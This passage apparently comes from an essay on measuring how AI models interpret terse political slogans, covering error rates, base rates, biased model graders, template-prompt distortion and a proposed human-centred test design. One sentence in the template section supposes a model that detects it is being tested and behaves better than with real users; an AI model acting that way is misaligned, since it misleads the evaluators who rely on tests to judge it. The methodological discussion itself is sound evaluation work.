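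Which model is better depends on how harmful each error is. The second model misses eight fewer extreme meanings but makes 18 more false attributions, so it is preferable only if a miss is more than 2.25 times as harmful as a false attribution. It is doubtful that a miss is that harmful in a one-line message in a private chat, but plausible when the user wants a leaflet. Reporting both error rates lets readers judge the harms themselves.

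The share of extreme messages in the test also affects how many flags are correct. If 50 of 100 test messages were extreme, the same detector would catch 40 of them and wrongly flag ten others, so 80% of its flags would be correct. If only one message in 100 were extreme, about 4% would be. Researchers often balance their test sets to have enough examples of each kind, so a developer who sees 80% in such a test could find that far fewer flags are correct after release, when extreme messages are rarer.

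An overall error rate can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose the 100 messages are split evenly between the two claims, with 45 mild and five extreme messages for each. The 18 false flags are 20% of all mild messages, but if 16 of them concern immigration, the model wrongly flags 36% of the mild messages about immigration and 4% of those about billionaires.

Developers already report both errors for other sensitive subjects. In Anthropic's test about suicide and self-harm, run without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.3% of risky requests and refused none of the benign ones. Anthropic's elections test combined results from 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests into one score, which was 99.8% for Sonnet 4.6. That is about one failure in 600, so it hardly matters which kind of request it involved. If the score were 80%, readers would need to know how many failures involved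 each kind.

### Who grades the graders?

If a grader interprets "out of control" in a particular way, it will mark replies accordingly. A grader that interprets the phrase as hostile may treat a reply about visa queues as evasive and reward a reminder that immigrants are people too. Using a grader from the same developer as the model being tested adds another risk, since models tend to favour their own writing. OpenAI had GPT-5 thinking grade replies that included its own, and Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude.

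To reduce this problem, Chalkidis had three models from China, Europe and the United States judge the political lean of other models' replies, and took the majority verdict. They agreed least about the war between Russia and Ukraine, where the Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, differed most from the other two. A panel like this makes it easier to notice a grader's politics. But nobody compared its verdicts with human judgments, and three models can agree because they make the same mistake.

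Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Whose Side Are You On?*. They had models respond to politicians' posts on X, and another model judged whether each response supported or opposed the post. Human reviewers decided that the judge was right about 31 of 35 direct replies and 28 of 35 comments on quoted posts. With so few cases, its true accuracy on the comments could easily be from about 64% to 90%. Many differences between models in such tests are smaller than the width of that range.

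Human graders disagree too. When two people labelled 200 of the posts as controversial or not, their kappa was 0.63, which is respectable but far from perfect. Researchers usually settle such disagreements by discussion or a majority vote, as Osman and colleagues did. For an ambiguous claim, though, the disagreement may be the most useful result. If five readers think "Billionaires shouldn't exist" is about taxes and four think it is about the whole economy, a majority vote would label the claim as being about taxes, even though the user's intent is still unclear.

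### Faithful or charitable?

Graders also need to know whether to reward the meaning the user expressed or the best version of it. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu et al., 2026) uses both standards. Its system turns an argument into premises and a conclusion, adding unstated premises where necessary, and repeats the process until a grader accepts the result. The researchers instructed that grader to "prefer the strongest sensible reading of ambiguous passages". But when they compared the finished reconstructions with those of other systems, they told the grader not to reward a version for being stronger or more charitable, and a faithful reconstruction had to keep any gap in the original argument.

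An older system always produced logically valid arguments, in which the conclusion follows from the premises, but often at the expense of faithfulness to what the author wrote. Leaving out ties, the grader judged it more faithful than the new system in only 21% of comparisons.

Ryu and colleagues also found that a single question about faithfulness missed too many errors. Of the reconstructions, 44% misrepresented at least one premise, for instance by turning a claim about one medicine into a claim about all medicines. 20% lacked an essential premise, and 48% included unnecessary premises. So they had the grader assess accuracy, completeness and parsimony separately. Only one human expert checked the grader, agreeing with 89% of its decisions on 120 pairs, and most of the arguments were much longer than a slogan.

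The same standards would help with short claims. If a user types "Billionaires shouldn't exist, because nobody earns a billion," a restatement shouldn't add a theory of what people deserve just to complete the argument. If another user types "Immigration is out of control, because nobody knows who is here," the restatement shouldn't add that the uncounted people are dangerous. The grader should mark either addition as an error, whether it makes the user sound wiser or nastier.

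### How test prompts distort the result

Researchers often build political test prompts from templates, such as "What is your opinion on [X]?", and fill in a topic and a stance. Chalkidis compared 2,700 of these with 2,700 prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote to imitate real ones. The prompts covered immigration, climate change, AI and three international conflicts. A panel of models rated GPT 5.4 mini's replies from −2 (entirely on one side) to +2 (entirely on the other).

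Replies to the supposedly neutral templates were an average of 0.48 points from the middle, compared with 0.07 for the imitations. The gaps were largest for climate change and Ukraine. For neutral requests for information about climate change, the model scored −1.63 with templates and −0.39 with imitations, where negative scores favour urgent action. The templates used the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which presupposes that a response is needed. A researcher could easily blame the model for a lean that came from the prompt.

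The size of the distortion varied. On immigration, neutral requests for information produced almost no lean with either method, but neutral requests for writing help scored −0.46 with templates and 0.00 with imitations. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues argue that tests should measure how far a model's stance moves with the wording as well as where it starts, and Chalkidis's results support this.

Templates may also reveal that the model is being tested. When Chalkidis asked which prompts a real person would probably have typed, people ranked templates below both other kinds, and models separated them even more sharply. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with a user, although this experiment didn't check whether the models changed their answers.

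The imitations seem the better choice, but one model wrote all of them, so they may reflect its version of how partisans talk. Some were also too vague, such as a question about "the war" that didn't specify which one. Chalkidis had these rewritten, which makes sense for measuring a model's stance, but a test of interpretation should keep them because it needs that vagueness.

Cleaning data can also remove the hard cases. Osman and colleagues dropped posts of three words or fewer because they were unlikely to contain enough information. That rule would have excluded "Billionaires shouldn't exist" and kept "Immigration is out of control", so the test would have included only one side's slogan.

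### A test that combines the methods

A better test would start with people rather than prompts. Researchers could run it in six steps:

1. Recruit people with varied politics from several countries and ask them to type short claims as they would to an assistant. Keep the vague ones.
2. Before anyone sees a reply, have each author record the content they meant, how strongly they hold the view, and what they wanted back. Let them answer "nothing that specific". Don't ask for their motive.
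3. Send the message to the model in an ordinary chat. In a separate session, ask the model to restate the claim and give a probability for each reading, so that the request doesn't influence its reply.
4. Show the author the reply and ask whether it answered what they meant. Then have them choose between the model's restatement and milder, stronger and improved versions, and rate the model's version on the five-point scale.
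5. If the model asks a question instead, let the author answer it, and subtract something from the score for the extra turn, as some clarification benchmarks do.
6. Have graders from several developers, and people from both political sides, score the reply on OpenAI's five axes without being told which model wrote it.

The person who wrote the message would decide whether the model understood it, and the graders would judge only how the reply treated that person. The results should list the Brier score, both error rates for each political side, and the graders' scores separately, because a single combined score would let a polite reply make up for a misunderstanding.

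To compare how a model treats each political side, researchers should match people by what they meant as well as by what they typed. Someone who wanted facts about wealth taxes should be as likely to get them as someone who wanted facts about border procedures. Researchers could also run an ideological Turing test, in which the model explains each recorded view and people who hold that view judge the explanation. If a model does well on this test but often misreads individual authors, it probably represents the views accurately but attributes them to the wrong people.

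The test would need many participants because extreme meanings are rare. If 9% of authors mean something extreme, collecting 100 extreme messages takes about 1,100 authors for each claim. Researchers could save money by recruiting more people with extreme views, but they would then have to adjust the share of correct flags to match ordinary users.

Paid participants who have just been asked to reflect on what they mean may also write more carefully than someone typing in a hurry. Researchers could check this by asking a small sample of real users, with their consent, what they had meant by a message. These answers would be less reliable because the users would already have seen the reply, but a large difference between the two groups would suggest that the paid participants may not represent real users.

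The hardest problem is that some authors will lie about what they meant. A person who uses coded language because it is deniable has good reason to record the innocent meaning, and the test would then mark a model wrong for noticing the hostile one. Anonymity may help a little. Researchers could also ask some participants to write messages that hide an extreme view, in equal numbers for each side, and report those results separately. Researchers would know what these messages meant, though people pretending to hide a view may do it differently from people with practice.
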